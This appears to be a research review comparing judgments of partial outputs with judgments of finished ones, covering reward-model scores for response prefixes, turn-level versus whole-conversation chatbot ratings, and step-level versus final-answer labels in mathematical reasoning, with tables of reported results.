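Scores for unfinished text would be useful in best-of-N, a common way to get a good answer in which developers generate many responses and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. If early scores could identify the hopeless responses, developers could stop generating them and save most of the computation.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, explain why a reward model trained on finished responses might not work for scoring partial ones. They prove that the usual training loss permits any scores for prefixes, because it depends only on the scores of finished responses. A reward model could therefore give every prefix a score of zero and every finished response the right score, and still fit the training data perfectly. Anyone who used it to choose a response word by word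 would get no guidance until the last word.

One proposal is to train the scoring model on prefixes as well as full responses. If response A beat response B, the first ten words of A are assumed to beat the first ten words of B, and so on for other lengths. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then forecasts the final comparison by giving the probability that the first prefix belongs to the winning response.

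In a like-for-like test on summaries of Reddit posts, a language model guided by these scores earned an average reward of 2.06, compared with 1.57 when guided by a reward model trained only on full responses. On chatbot dialogue, both averaged −0.97, so the theoretical flaw visibly lowered the reward only on the summaries.

Although the theorem shows that prefix scores can be meaningless, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) found in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that ordinary reward models often give useful scores for partial responses. In one example, the prompt asked for help hacking into someone's bank account. A response that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when finished, while one that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50.

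"Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection" reports an experiment that generated 1,000 responses for one example and scored each after 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Stopping every response that scored lower at that point than the eventual winner did would have saved about 85.5 per cent of the tokens and still returned the same winner. That saving requires hindsight, because nobody knows the winner's early score in advance. The paper's practical method, speculative rejection, repeatedly discards the lowest-scoring fraction of the unfinished responses. On one graphics processor, it matched the reward that best-of-N would need 16 to 32 processors to reach.

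This is fairly strong evidence that early and late scores are related. Sun and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, so differences between easy and hard prompts couldn't inflate the correlation. However, a response that has ended by the cutoff gets the same score both times, so including many short responses would make early scores look more predictive than they are. Sun and colleagues also expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt.

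Where the text is cut also seems to matter. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut responses at points where the language model's prediction of the next word was very uncertain, which tend to fall where one idea ends and another begins. Reward models were more accurate on these prefixes than on prefixes of a fixed length, and their scores for these prefixes correlated better with their scores for the full responses. Cutting at full stops also led to good final responses, but took more computation. People would presumably also find a complete sentence easier to judge than half of one.

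Li and colleagues also found that longer prefixes tended to get higher scores. This doesn't affect comparisons between prefixes of the same length, but it would distort a comparison between a prefix and the finished response, where a score could rise from 3 to 6 just because the text got longer.

### Near chance, or nearly 90 per cent

Newer results look much worse for ordinary reward models and much better for ones trained to forecast. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models of several sizes on the Skywork data. On pairs the models hadn't seen, he measured how often they picked the winning response from the first half of each response and how often they did so from the full text.

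For comparison, he trained models with two extra penalties. One penalised the gap between each token's score and the final score, and the other penalised the gap between neighbouring tokens' scores. Together they push each intermediate score towards the average final score of responses that begin the same way, so the models learn to forecast the final score.

| Size of model (billions of parameters) | Ordinary model, first half | Forecasting model, first half | Forecasting model, full response |
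|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48.0% | 63.5% | 84.2% |
| 8 | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| 32 | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.6% |

The ordinary models did little better than chance, which seems to contradict speculative rejection. Several differences could explain this. Sun and colleagues compared responses at the same number of tokens, whereas Nikulkov compared first halves, which can differ greatly in length, and longer prefixes tend to score higher. Sun and colleagues also checked a reward model's early scores against its own later scores, while Nikulkov checked them against the labels. Prefix scores may also behave differently from one reward model to another, since ordinary training doesn't determine them.

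The 88.9 per cent figure is the best evidence that the first halves of two responses are usually enough to predict which one will win. The largest model scored less than five percentage points lower without the second halves. But it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled pairs, far more than an annotator gets to practise on. It may also have used cues that an annotator would ignore. For example, if stronger chatbots wrote most of the winning responses, an opening that identified the chatbot would predict the label regardless of the opening's quality. Qi and colleagues also used the Skywork data, so the two studies could share this weakness.

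Nikulkov's Fibonacci example shows how a late error can lower the score of a response that started well. The prompt asked for the first ten numbers, and one response gave 10 instead of 8. The forecasting model's score dropped sharply at the error, then partly recovered as the response got later numbers right. Another response listed all ten numbers correctly, but the score fell when it added an eleventh, which a reader of the first ten could not have known about.

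Nikulkov acknowledges that the intermediate scores represent the expected final outcome, not the quality of the prefix itself. These forecasts are only approximately right. Their errors shrink as the prefix gets longer but remain partly predictable, which wouldn't be true of a perfectly calibrated forecast.

The ideal score for a prefix depends on how the score will be used. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that if you continue from one prefix and return one completion, the ideal score is the average value of the possible completions. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion.

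The average score of an opening's continuations and the best score from several attempts can rank the same openings differently. Suppose one opening always leads to a response worth 6, while another leads to a 10 one time in five and a 2 otherwise. The risky opening averages 3.6, so the safe one is better for a single attempt. With twenty attempts, the risky opening produces at least one 10 about 99 per cent of the time, so it is better if you can keep the best response. An annotator asked which opening is better could reasonably have either situation in mind.

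*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a method that scores an AI agent's unfinished work against a rubric to predict whether the finished code will pass its tests. The method is designed to compare several attempts after the same number of steps. When the researchers instead used it to follow single attempts on 500 programming tasks, scoring them every ten steps, the scores rose as the attempts got longer and became very inaccurate. They conclude that the method can compare attempts at the same stage but can't yet track one attempt from beginning to end.

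An early score can be good enough for choosing which of several unfinished outputs to continue, because developers only need to rank the candidates at a shared cutoff. The same score can still be unusable for measuring whether one output is getting better, so anyone who wants to reward each part of a response needs scores that mean the same thing at every point.

### The missing human comparison

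All of these prefix scores come from models. There appears to be no published study in which people compared the openings of two chatbot responses and then the finished versions. Rashid and colleagues note that most preference datasets contain no comparisons of unfinished text, and they suggest this is because such text is hard for annotators to compare.

The closest human evidence comes from responses that a length limit cut off by accident. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators labelled 48 responses to medical and mathematical questions as correct, incorrect or erroneous. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.63 on the 38 complete responses and 0.14 on the ten that were cut off.

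A plausible explanation for this large drop is that when a solution stops before giving an answer, one annotator may grade the working so far while another marks the answer as missing. But ten responses are far too few for a reliable estimate. The cut-off responses may also have been longer or more confusing to begin with, and nobody labelled finished versions of them.

A larger dataset suggests that length could account for much of the difference. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), 258 of 900 answers ended mid-text. Three language-model judges disagreed with the main human annotator on 20 to 23 per cent of those. They also disagreed on 18 to 19 per cent of complete answers of at least 96 tokens, but on only 4 to 5 per cent of answers with 32 tokens or fewer. Disagreement rose with length whether or not the answer was complete, so cutting an answer off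 may itself add little difficulty.

Both studies measure whether different judges agree about the same text, not whether one person's early verdict matches their later one.

PreferRead suggests that anyone who runs the missing experiment should check that participants read the finished responses to the end, perhaps with a question about the last paragraph, as de Langis and colleagues recommend for annotation tasks in general. Some participants will stop before they reach the new material, and their two verdicts will then match because they judged the same text twice. The experimenters would also want some participants to read without that check, because the preferences developers collect from ordinary annotators include verdicts from people who skip the endings.

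## Ratings of single turns and of whole conversations

Several research groups have collected ratings of both single turns and whole conversations. A turn here is one message from the chatbot, and a rating given as the message arrives counts as a momentary judgment.

In most of these studies, however, raters scored the turns after the conversation had ended, often with later messages in view, so they already knew something about what came next even though they were rating only part of the output. The studies date mostly from 2019 to 2022. Their chatbots were far weaker than today's, and in some studies people played the chatbot's part.

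### Five methods and four chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five rating methods on four related chatbots in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. The main chatbot, BlenderBot3B, had 2.7 billion parameters. The second had 90 million, and the third was BlenderBot3B without a minimum reply length. The fourth, Reddit3B, was trained on Reddit posts but not fine-tuned on dialogue. The chatbot took six turns in every conversation.

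In the pairwise turn method, a worker saw two replies after each message, one from each chatbot, and chose the one they would prefer in a long conversation. The chat then continued from the chosen reply. In the pairwise conversation method, workers read two finished conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. A variant used conversations that each chatbot had held with itself.

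For the other two methods, a worker chatted with one chatbot in a single session, marking each reply as it came and scoring the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The table omits the variant and shows how often BlenderBot3B came out ahead under each method when the question was about preference.

| Opponent | Pairwise, turns | Pairwise, whole conversations | One chatbot, turns | One chatbot, final score |
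|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit3B (no fine-tuning) | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| 90-million-parameter version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version with no minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |

About half of the gap between 93 and 70 per cent against Reddit3B arises because the researchers counted majorities, which can make a clear preference look nearly unanimous. They ignored the first turn, which is mostly greetings, and gave each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the other five. BlenderBot3B won 82 per cent of those turns. If it had won each one independently with that probability, it would have won the majority in 96 per cent of conversations.

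The remaining 12 points may not reflect a difference between momentary and retrospective judgment, because workers who chose between replies were taking part in the conversation, while those who judged whole conversations were reading other people's. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to the person it is addressed to. That would also fit the results for another question, which chatbot sounded more human, where the figures were 93 per cent for turns and 54 per cent for conversations.

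No one judged the same conversation both ways, either. In the turn-by-turn comparisons, the chat continued from the chosen reply, so the conversations mixed the two chatbots' messages. Workers rejected most of Reddit3B's replies, which removed them from the chat, so it rarely had to continue from its own nonsensical replies. When the same people rated a single chatbot both ways, the pattern reversed, and the final scores favoured BlenderBot3B more than the turn ratings did.

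The gap between 49 and 56 per cent for the models of different size is too small to interpret. The pairwise turn comparisons averaged 231 choices from about 39 conversations, so chance alone could move such a figure by about 16 percentage points either way. The first turn of this comparison is more informative. BlenderBot3B did very badly on it, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the smaller model, so workers who judged only that turn would have been choosing based on the greeting.

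Smith and colleagues suspect that turn ratings work best when one chatbot plainly fails to make sense, and that ratings of whole conversations reveal subtle differences better. They acknowledge that three pairs of chatbots are too few to establish this.

### Where the decisive turn falls

Smith and colleagues also checked which turn ratings best predicted the same worker's final score. Later turns had more influence, which they thought might be a recency bias. But the early turns of these chats were mostly pleasantries, which tell a rater little about a chatbot's quality. Each worker also gave both kinds of rating in one session, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the ratings more alike. Giving live ratings can also change how people weigh the parts of an experience, as the experiments on pain suggested.

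*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) found a similar pattern in 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five workers judged each conversation. They first rated three of the recommender's messages, with the user's next message in view. They then rated the whole conversation on a new page and couldn't change their earlier answers.

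A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than the preceding turns did. About 11 per cent of the workers' comments mentioned late success, such as a system that "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". Forty-three per cent of the messages that workers rated irrelevant came from conversations that most workers still found satisfactory.

Workers rated 64 per cent of the inefficient conversations satisfactory. This doesn't look like a failure of memory, and it makes sense if they cared more about the result than about how efficiently they got it. Someone who asks for a film and gets a good suggestion on the fourth attempt has what they asked for, and has lost only a little time on the three bad suggestions.

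A pleasant goodbye might also raise a conversation's rating without making the conversation more useful. *Tartan* (2018) describes a chatbot that competed for Amazon's Alexa Prize. Users rated conversations 11 per cent higher when they ended with the chatbot's goodbye script than when Amazon's software cut them off. But the software cut conversations off when it detected that a user wanted to leave, and those users may already have been annoyed.

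Evidence from conversational search points the other way. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected 1,131 conversations in which 51 people asked their own questions and a human assistant looked up the answers. After each conversation, the user rated every turn in order and then the conversation as a whole. Turn ratings predicted overall satisfaction best when the researchers gave more weight to early turns, but the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

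The two results are compatible if the rating of a whole conversation depends on the turn that settles the user's request. In a search for a film, that is often the last turn. The conversations that Chu and colleagues studied had only about three assistant turns, and the first probably answered the question the user came to ask. No study has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by writing two versions of each conversation with the same number of turns, placing the useful answer early in one and late in the other.

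### The person who took part and the person who reads

Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, compared chatbot users' ratings of their own conversations with ratings by people who read the conversations later. The comparison used 687 spoken conversations, not the paper's new ConTurE dataset, which has 119 written conversations with a rating for each turn. For each spoken conversation, an annotator marked each of the chatbot's replies as acceptable or faulty and gave the whole conversation a score from 1 to 5.

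The average of the turn marks tracked the annotator's overall score reasonably well, but not the user's. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users forget parts of a spoken conversation, whereas annotators can reread the transcript. A simpler possible explanation is that the annotator gave both the turn marks and an overall score, while the user was a different person with different tastes and needs.

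The search conversations help distinguish between these explanations, because Chu and colleagues collected both kinds of rating from the users and from outside annotators. They paired a satisfactory conversation with an unsatisfactory one from the same user and tested how well different ratings identified the satisfactory one.

| Ratings used to predict the user's overall verdict | Correct predictions |
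|---|---|
| The user's own turn ratings, averaged | 87% |
| Outside annotators' turn ratings, averaged | 67% |
| Outside annotators' ratings of the whole conversation | 65% |

Switching from the user to an outsider lowered agreement by about 20 percentage points. Whether the outsiders had rated single turns or the whole conversation made almost no difference. This suggests that the mismatch in the spoken conversations arose mostly because different people disagreed, rather than because early judgments differed from late ones.

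The 87 per cent is probably too high, though. Users rated all the turns immediately before giving their overall verdict, and Chu and colleagues warn that this encouraged them to base that verdict on the turn ratings.

Outsiders also missed things that mattered to the user. In conversations where the outsider's and user's ratings differed by at least two grades, users most often complained that the answers were too short, and a few objected to a slow reply or an aggressive tone. On a five-point scale, outsiders gave the same grade as the user for 39 per cent of turns but only 33 per cent of whole conversations. It may be easier to judge whether an answer addresses a question than whether the user was satisfied.

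### This reply, or the conversation so far?

Someone rating a conversation as it happens can score either the latest reply alone or the whole conversation so far. Scoring the conversation so far is much closer to judging a partial output, and it seems to be much harder to do consistently.

In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) gave eight people 30 goals to achieve with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. For half of the goals, the participants rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5. For the other half, they rated the interaction so far after every turn. Separate groups of three annotators then rated the same turns in the same two ways.

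| What people rated | Correlation between annotators | Correlation with the user's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The latest reply | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| The interaction so far | 0.20 | 0.32 |

This result may not apply to chatbot responses in general, where it would make ratings of prefixes too noisy to compare with anything. "So far" was unusually ambiguous in these conversations. A user might ask for music, then cancel an appointment, then ask about the weather, and the annotators barely agreed on where one interaction stopped and the next began (Cohen's kappa was 0.16). "So far" should be easier to judge in an essay, which has a single topic and an obvious beginning.

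The annotators who rated single replies also used the user's next message as evidence. If the user rephrased a request, the previous reply had probably failed. Their ratings were more reliable partly because the annotators had this hindsight, which a rater who sees only the prefix doesn't have.

### Turning turn ratings into one score

An aggregation rule combines many momentary judgments into one score. Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, tested several such rules on conversations in which one person looked up facts on Wikipedia for another. The users had rated their satisfaction with the whole conversation but not with each turn. In place of turn ratings, the researchers used scores from METEOR, which measures how closely a reply matches a reference answer. They then checked how often each rule's scores ranked two conversations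 in the same order as the users' ratings.

| Aggregation rule | Agreement with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Highest turn score | 54.1% |
| Average with equal weights | 53.3% |
| Average with more weight on later turns | 53.2% |
| Average with more weight on earlier turns | 53.2% |
| Sum | 53.0% |
| Lowest turn score | 48.1% |
| Random scores | 43.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best answer in a conversation may matter most. They also tentatively conclude that earlier turns matter less, but the data hardly support this, since the rules that favour early turns did as well as those that favour late ones.

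Even the best rule beat chance by less than it seems. The random scores were whole numbers from −1 to 5, so two of them would tie one time in seven. If ties count as failures, the expected baseline is 3/7, or about 43 per cent, almost exactly the reported figure. A coin flip that never ties would score 50 per cent, only four points below the best rule. METEOR is also a poor substitute for a person's opinion of a reply, so this experiment can't settle how people combine their opinions.

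In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to weight the turns, using 3,129 Alexa conversations. Experts had rated the turns, and users had rated the conversations. The network's predictions correlated at 0.70 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for an earlier model that took a plain average of predicted turn ratings. The network gave more weight to bad turns, which suggests that failures matter more than successes.

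However, the learned weights produced nearly a plain average. In a 12-turn example, they ranged from 0.073 to 0.090, while equal weights would have been 0.083 each. The network also had more information about the wording of each message than the earlier model did, and a version without special weights for the turns reached 0.66. Most of the improvement may therefore not have come from the aggregation rule.

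The network also made mistakes about individual users. In one conversation, the system failed twice to book a restaurant table and offered no alternatives. The user gave the conversation a 4, but the network predicted 2.3 because a model fitted to many people's ratings can't account for someone who is unusually forgiving.

None of these studies found a method much better than the plain average, and none tested the peak-end rule. In the research on remembered experiences, averages did about as well as that rule. A sum is harder to justify because it depends on the conversation's length, which can be a result of satisfaction. In the search conversations, satisfied users received an average of 3.15 assistant turns and dissatisfied users 2.62, perhaps because good answers encouraged people to ask more.

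Smith and colleagues' majority count helps researchers rank two chatbots with fewer conversations because it exaggerates small, consistent differences between them. But it ignores how much better one reply was than another, so a chatbot could win three turns narrowly, lose two by a wide margin and still win the conversation.

### Faults that no single turn contains

A rater with a perfect memory could still score a conversation lower than every one of its turns. Suppose a user asks for a film recommendation five times and the chatbot suggests a different good film each time. In another conversation, it suggests the same good film all five times. If raters see each reply separately, both conversations receive the same five scores, so no way of combining the scores can distinguish the conversations, although users would prefer the first.

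*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) defines three faults of this kind. A chatbot can contradict itself, contradict or misremember something the user said, or repeat information inappropriately. Raters can mark each fault on the turn where it occurs, but only if they have read the earlier turns.

In a pilot study by Finch and colleagues, students held 30-message conversations with six chatbots and rated each conversation from 1 to 5. DukeNet and CEM averaged only 1.9 and 1.1. Both were reasonably good at single replies, but Finch and colleagues dropped them from the main study because they couldn't sustain a satisfying conversation.

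People who rate each turn live can catch these faults, because they have seen everything up to that point. They would give a low score to the fifth suggestion of the same film. But turn ratings may still understate the damage. A user who discovers that a chatbot has forgotten their allergy may mark down one reply, then decide not to trust any of its recipes.

### When a later turn changes an earlier one

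New information can also make ratings of single turns differ from a rating of the whole conversation. Suppose a user plans to visit a museum on Monday. In its first three replies, the assistant confirms that the museum is open, gives directions and recommends a nearby café, and the user rates each reply 5. The fourth reply mentions that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the user rates it 2. The four ratings average 4.25, but the user could reasonably rate the whole conversation 1.

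The ending shows how good the earlier turns were, so this isn't a memory error, just as it wasn't for the proof whose last line contradicts the theorem. An aggregation rule that gives extra weight to the end would move the score in the right direction here, but it would also do so if the assistant had merely ended with an awkward goodbye.

Researchers could distinguish the effect of new information from that of forgetting by asking people to rate the turns again after the conversation, using the transcript. In the museum example, the first rating would fall from 5 to 1, and the average of the new ratings would be much closer to the overall verdict. If the new turn ratings matched the old ones and the overall verdict still differed, the cause would have to be something other than new information, such as forgetting, a fault that spans several turns, or a preference about how conversations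 should end. None of the studies here collected both sets of turn ratings and an overall rating.

### Current models

No one appears to have published a replication of Smith and colleagues' experiment in which people judge current chatbots both ways. This matters because Reddit3B often gave replies that made no sense in context. Modern chatbots rarely do, so a turn-by-turn rater has fewer obvious failures to catch. Their conversations can also run much longer than six turns, which leaves more room for contradictions and forgotten details.

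Two studies from 2026 address parts of this question. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the safety of each exchange in a conversation without seeing the earlier messages. The average of these scores closely tracked the scores for full conversations. This is encouraging for automated audits, but a model rather than a person scored the exchanges, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a reply.

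*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses people's past ratings to predict how much a particular user would like different replies at a fixed point in a conversation. It adjusts for each person's rating habits, which addresses the disagreement between users and outsiders. But it compares replies only at that point, so it doesn't test which reply would lead to a better conversation.

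In another 2026 experiment, a model judged its own conversations. A simulated user scolded Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for eight turns, and the conversation then ended in one of several ways. After each turn the model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7, and later it chose which of two complete transcripts had been better to go through. Its choices did not consistently follow either the sum of its ratings or the last rating. In one case it preferred a transcript that ended with an apology and praise, whose ratings totalled 48.4, to a reordered version that ended with scolding and totalled 52.8. In another it preferred the transcript with the lower final rating, 1.29 against 1.85. When the experimenter swapped the labels, it chose the same transcript in only 55 of 84 comparisons. These are a model's reports about itself, so they aren't evidence about how people judge chatbots,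 but they give developers who use models as judges a reason to check whether turn ratings and choices between transcripts agree before substituting one for the other.

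## Labels on reasoning steps and verdicts on finished work

Mathematics problems are good for comparing judgments of individual steps with judgments of the whole solution because they have right answers. Most conversations don't, so when turn ratings and an overall rating disagree, it's hard to tell which is mistaken.

A program can usually label the outcome by comparing the final answer with the known one. Checking whether a sentence of reasoning is valid is harder to automate, so researchers have paid people to label each step of a solution. If every step is sound and complete, the answer must be right, but a right answer can also follow from bad steps.

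### What annotators mark and where they stop

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected step labels for solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A mistake was major if the step contained false information or had to be undone to reach the right solution. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake correct and the rest incorrect.

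OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems. The labellers knew each problem's final answer but had no reference solution. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked all other steps negative, so a correct calculation could get a negative label if it was too hard to check.

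In the first phase of the project, labellers chose between several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a step they had approved. Some solutions then got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Labellers found each step reasonable, but together the steps made very little progress.

In the second phase, which produced about 95 per cent of the labels, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first negative step. Stopping there saved labour. It also made step labels easier to compare with outcome labels, because the only thing they added for a wrong solution was the location of its first error.

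Stopping there also avoids having to decide whether later steps that build on an error are correct, which depends on how "correct" is defined. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when x is 3, then does flawless algebra with the wrong value.

Step labels resemble momentary judgments in that a labeller who stops at step 4 has judged only the first four steps. But that labeller already knows the right answer, and Uesato's annotators also had a full reference solution. Someone reading an unfinished solution to an open problem would have neither.

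### Training on steps or on answers

Uesato and colleagues trained one model to imitate solutions written by people and another only on whether its final answers were right. The models' error rates on final answers were similar, at 22.3 and 23.5 per cent. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4 per cent of those from the model that imitated people had mistakes in the reasoning, compared with 19.8 per cent of those from the model trained on answers.

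The reasoning figures are much less certain than the answer figures. Two annotators checked each solution, and 19.8 per cent is an average of their verdicts. The rate would be 7.9 per cent if both had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough. The annotators agreed on 87 per cent of these evaluation solutions, but the reported Cohen's kappa of 0.34 implies chance agreement of about 80 per cent, because most of the solutions were sound.

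Agreement was far higher (kappa 0.915) when annotators located the first mistake in solutions to problems the model usually got wrong. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer often comes from one obvious mistake, while mistakes that still lead to a right answer are subtler. Step labels therefore seem least reliable when they contradict the outcome label.

Lightman and colleagues compared reward models rather than the models that write solutions. They trained one on step labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model picked a solution with the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time and the answer-trained model 63.8 per cent. Taking the most common answer scored 61.3 per cent.

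The two training sets differed in size and in how the researchers had chosen the solutions, so the comparison wasn't like for like. To control for these differences, the researchers used their large step-trained model as a substitute annotator and labelled the same solutions in three ways to train smaller reward models. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Labelling a whole solution correct only if the large model marked none of its steps as wrong worked better than labelling it by its final answer, which suggests that right answers with bad reasoning had been making the outcome-trained models less accurate.

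These tests scored only final answers, so they show that step labels help a reward model pick solutions with correct answers, but not that those solutions were better reasoned. Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels than Uesato's team did, and they attribute the difference mainly to the amount of data, since Uesato's team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

Uesato's team also found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels on 85 per cent of steps. It agreed with the outcome labels it had learned from on only 77 per cent of steps. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. So for easy arithmetic, training on outcomes can teach a model something close to step checking.

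### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

ProcessBench directly measures the divergence between labels on reasoning steps and verdicts on finished work. Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems of increasing difficulty. Half the solutions had right final answers and half had wrong ones. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution and marked it.

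| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed: flawed solutions | First three experts agreed: sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, more than half of the solutions with right answers contained a step that the experts rejected. The experts accepted every step of a solution with a wrong answer in under 1 per cent of cases, and the researchers discarded those. Across all the Omni-MATH solutions, half of which had wrong answers, the outcome label matched the experts' verdict on the reasoning 74 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GSM8K.

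Some of the experts' objections were to missing conditions or justifications, which the definition of an error included, so a count of false statements alone would be lower. The researchers kept a solution only if three of up to five experts gave the same verdict, including the same location for the error, and this removed about 30 per cent of solutions. The rule probably removed more flawed solutions than sound ones, because experts who agreed that a solution was flawed could still disagree about where the error was. The rule also means that agreement across all the solutions the experts saw was lower than the table suggests.

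The models date from 2024, and current models solve many of these problems easily, so the percentages don't describe them. The link with difficulty seems more likely to last, because Zheng and colleagues found it for every model they tested, and no model stood out as much worse than the others.

The gap between 3.5 and 51.8 per cent reflects the difference between judging the reasoning and judging the result, so it isn't evidence that people change their minds between the middle of a solution and the end. The experts had the complete solution and a reference solution in front of them, and the outcome label came from comparing answers. An expert who gave a single retrospective verdict on the whole solution would presumably object to the same bad step.

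### Finishing the solution from every step

Expert labels are expensive, so many researchers compute step labels instead. They cut a solution off after each step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight completions per step. The "soft" label is the share of completions that succeeded, and the "hard" label is "correct" if at least one did.

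A completion label is a forecast of the outcome, whereas a human step label is a verdict on the work so far. Suppose 16 of the 64 pupils in a school year walk to school, and a user asks what percentage that is. A model might produce these steps:

| Step | Human label | Completions that reach 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 64 pupils walk, so the fraction is 16/64 | Correct | 8 of 8 |
| Cross out the 6 on the top and the bottom, which leaves 1/4 | Wrong | 8 of 8 |
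| 1/4 is 25 per cent | None, because the labeller has stopped | 8 of 8 |

Crossing out digits isn't a valid way to simplify a fraction, and it works for 16/64 only by coincidence. If 26 pupils walked, the same method would give 2/4, or 50 per cent, when the true figure is about 41. But anyone who continues from 1/4 will get 25 per cent, so the completion labels and the outcome label are all favourable. Only a person or program that checks the second step itself will find the error.

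Real solutions contain similar accidents. In one from Uesato and colleagues, a boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet it travels. The model wrote 0.2 litres for every 10 feet, later calculated a total of 1.6 litres, and then gave the correct final answer of 16.

Completion labels can also be wrong about good steps, because they depend on the completing model's ability as well as on the step. If a correct step leaves a hard problem that the model solves only 10 per cent of the time, all eight attempts will fail, and the step will get a bad label, 43 per cent of the time. If the model recovers from a wrong step 30 per cent of the time, that step will get a good label 94 per cent of the time.

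Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model chose one of eight solutions and scored a point if the final answer was right. In the ProcessBench test, it had to identify the first error or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

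| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (public Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (the researchers' own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model that judged each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though they made up the smallest dataset. In the best-of-8 test, where only the final answer counted, the researchers' own completion labels came first. The differences on that test were small, though, and choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2 per cent, better than all four reward models.

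The format of the ProcessBench test may have favoured the human labels, because it uses nearly the same question that PRM800K's labellers had answered. But the results also vary with difficulty as you'd expect if completion labels are forecasts. On grade-school problems, the researchers' own completion labels beat human labels at finding errors, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2, but on Omni-MATH they scored 19.8 against 44.3. On hard problems, the completing model has more chances to fail after a good step, and solutions that reach the right answer more often contain bad steps.

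The clearest result is for solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Averaged over the four sets of problems, the reward model trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2 per cent of these solutions, while the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's completion labels found it in 3.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues got better training data by keeping only solutions where the completions and a language-model judge located the first error in the same place. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40 per cent of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

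A model may not need to finish its reasoning to answer correctly. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped models partway through their reasoning and recorded which answer they favoured. On 500 ten-option questions, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B was right 50.4 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 60.0 per cent when stopped after 512 tokens, 70.8 per cent after 2,048 and 76.8 per cent when allowed to finish. Runs that ended before the cutoff kept their normal answers, so part of the rise comes from finished reasoning.

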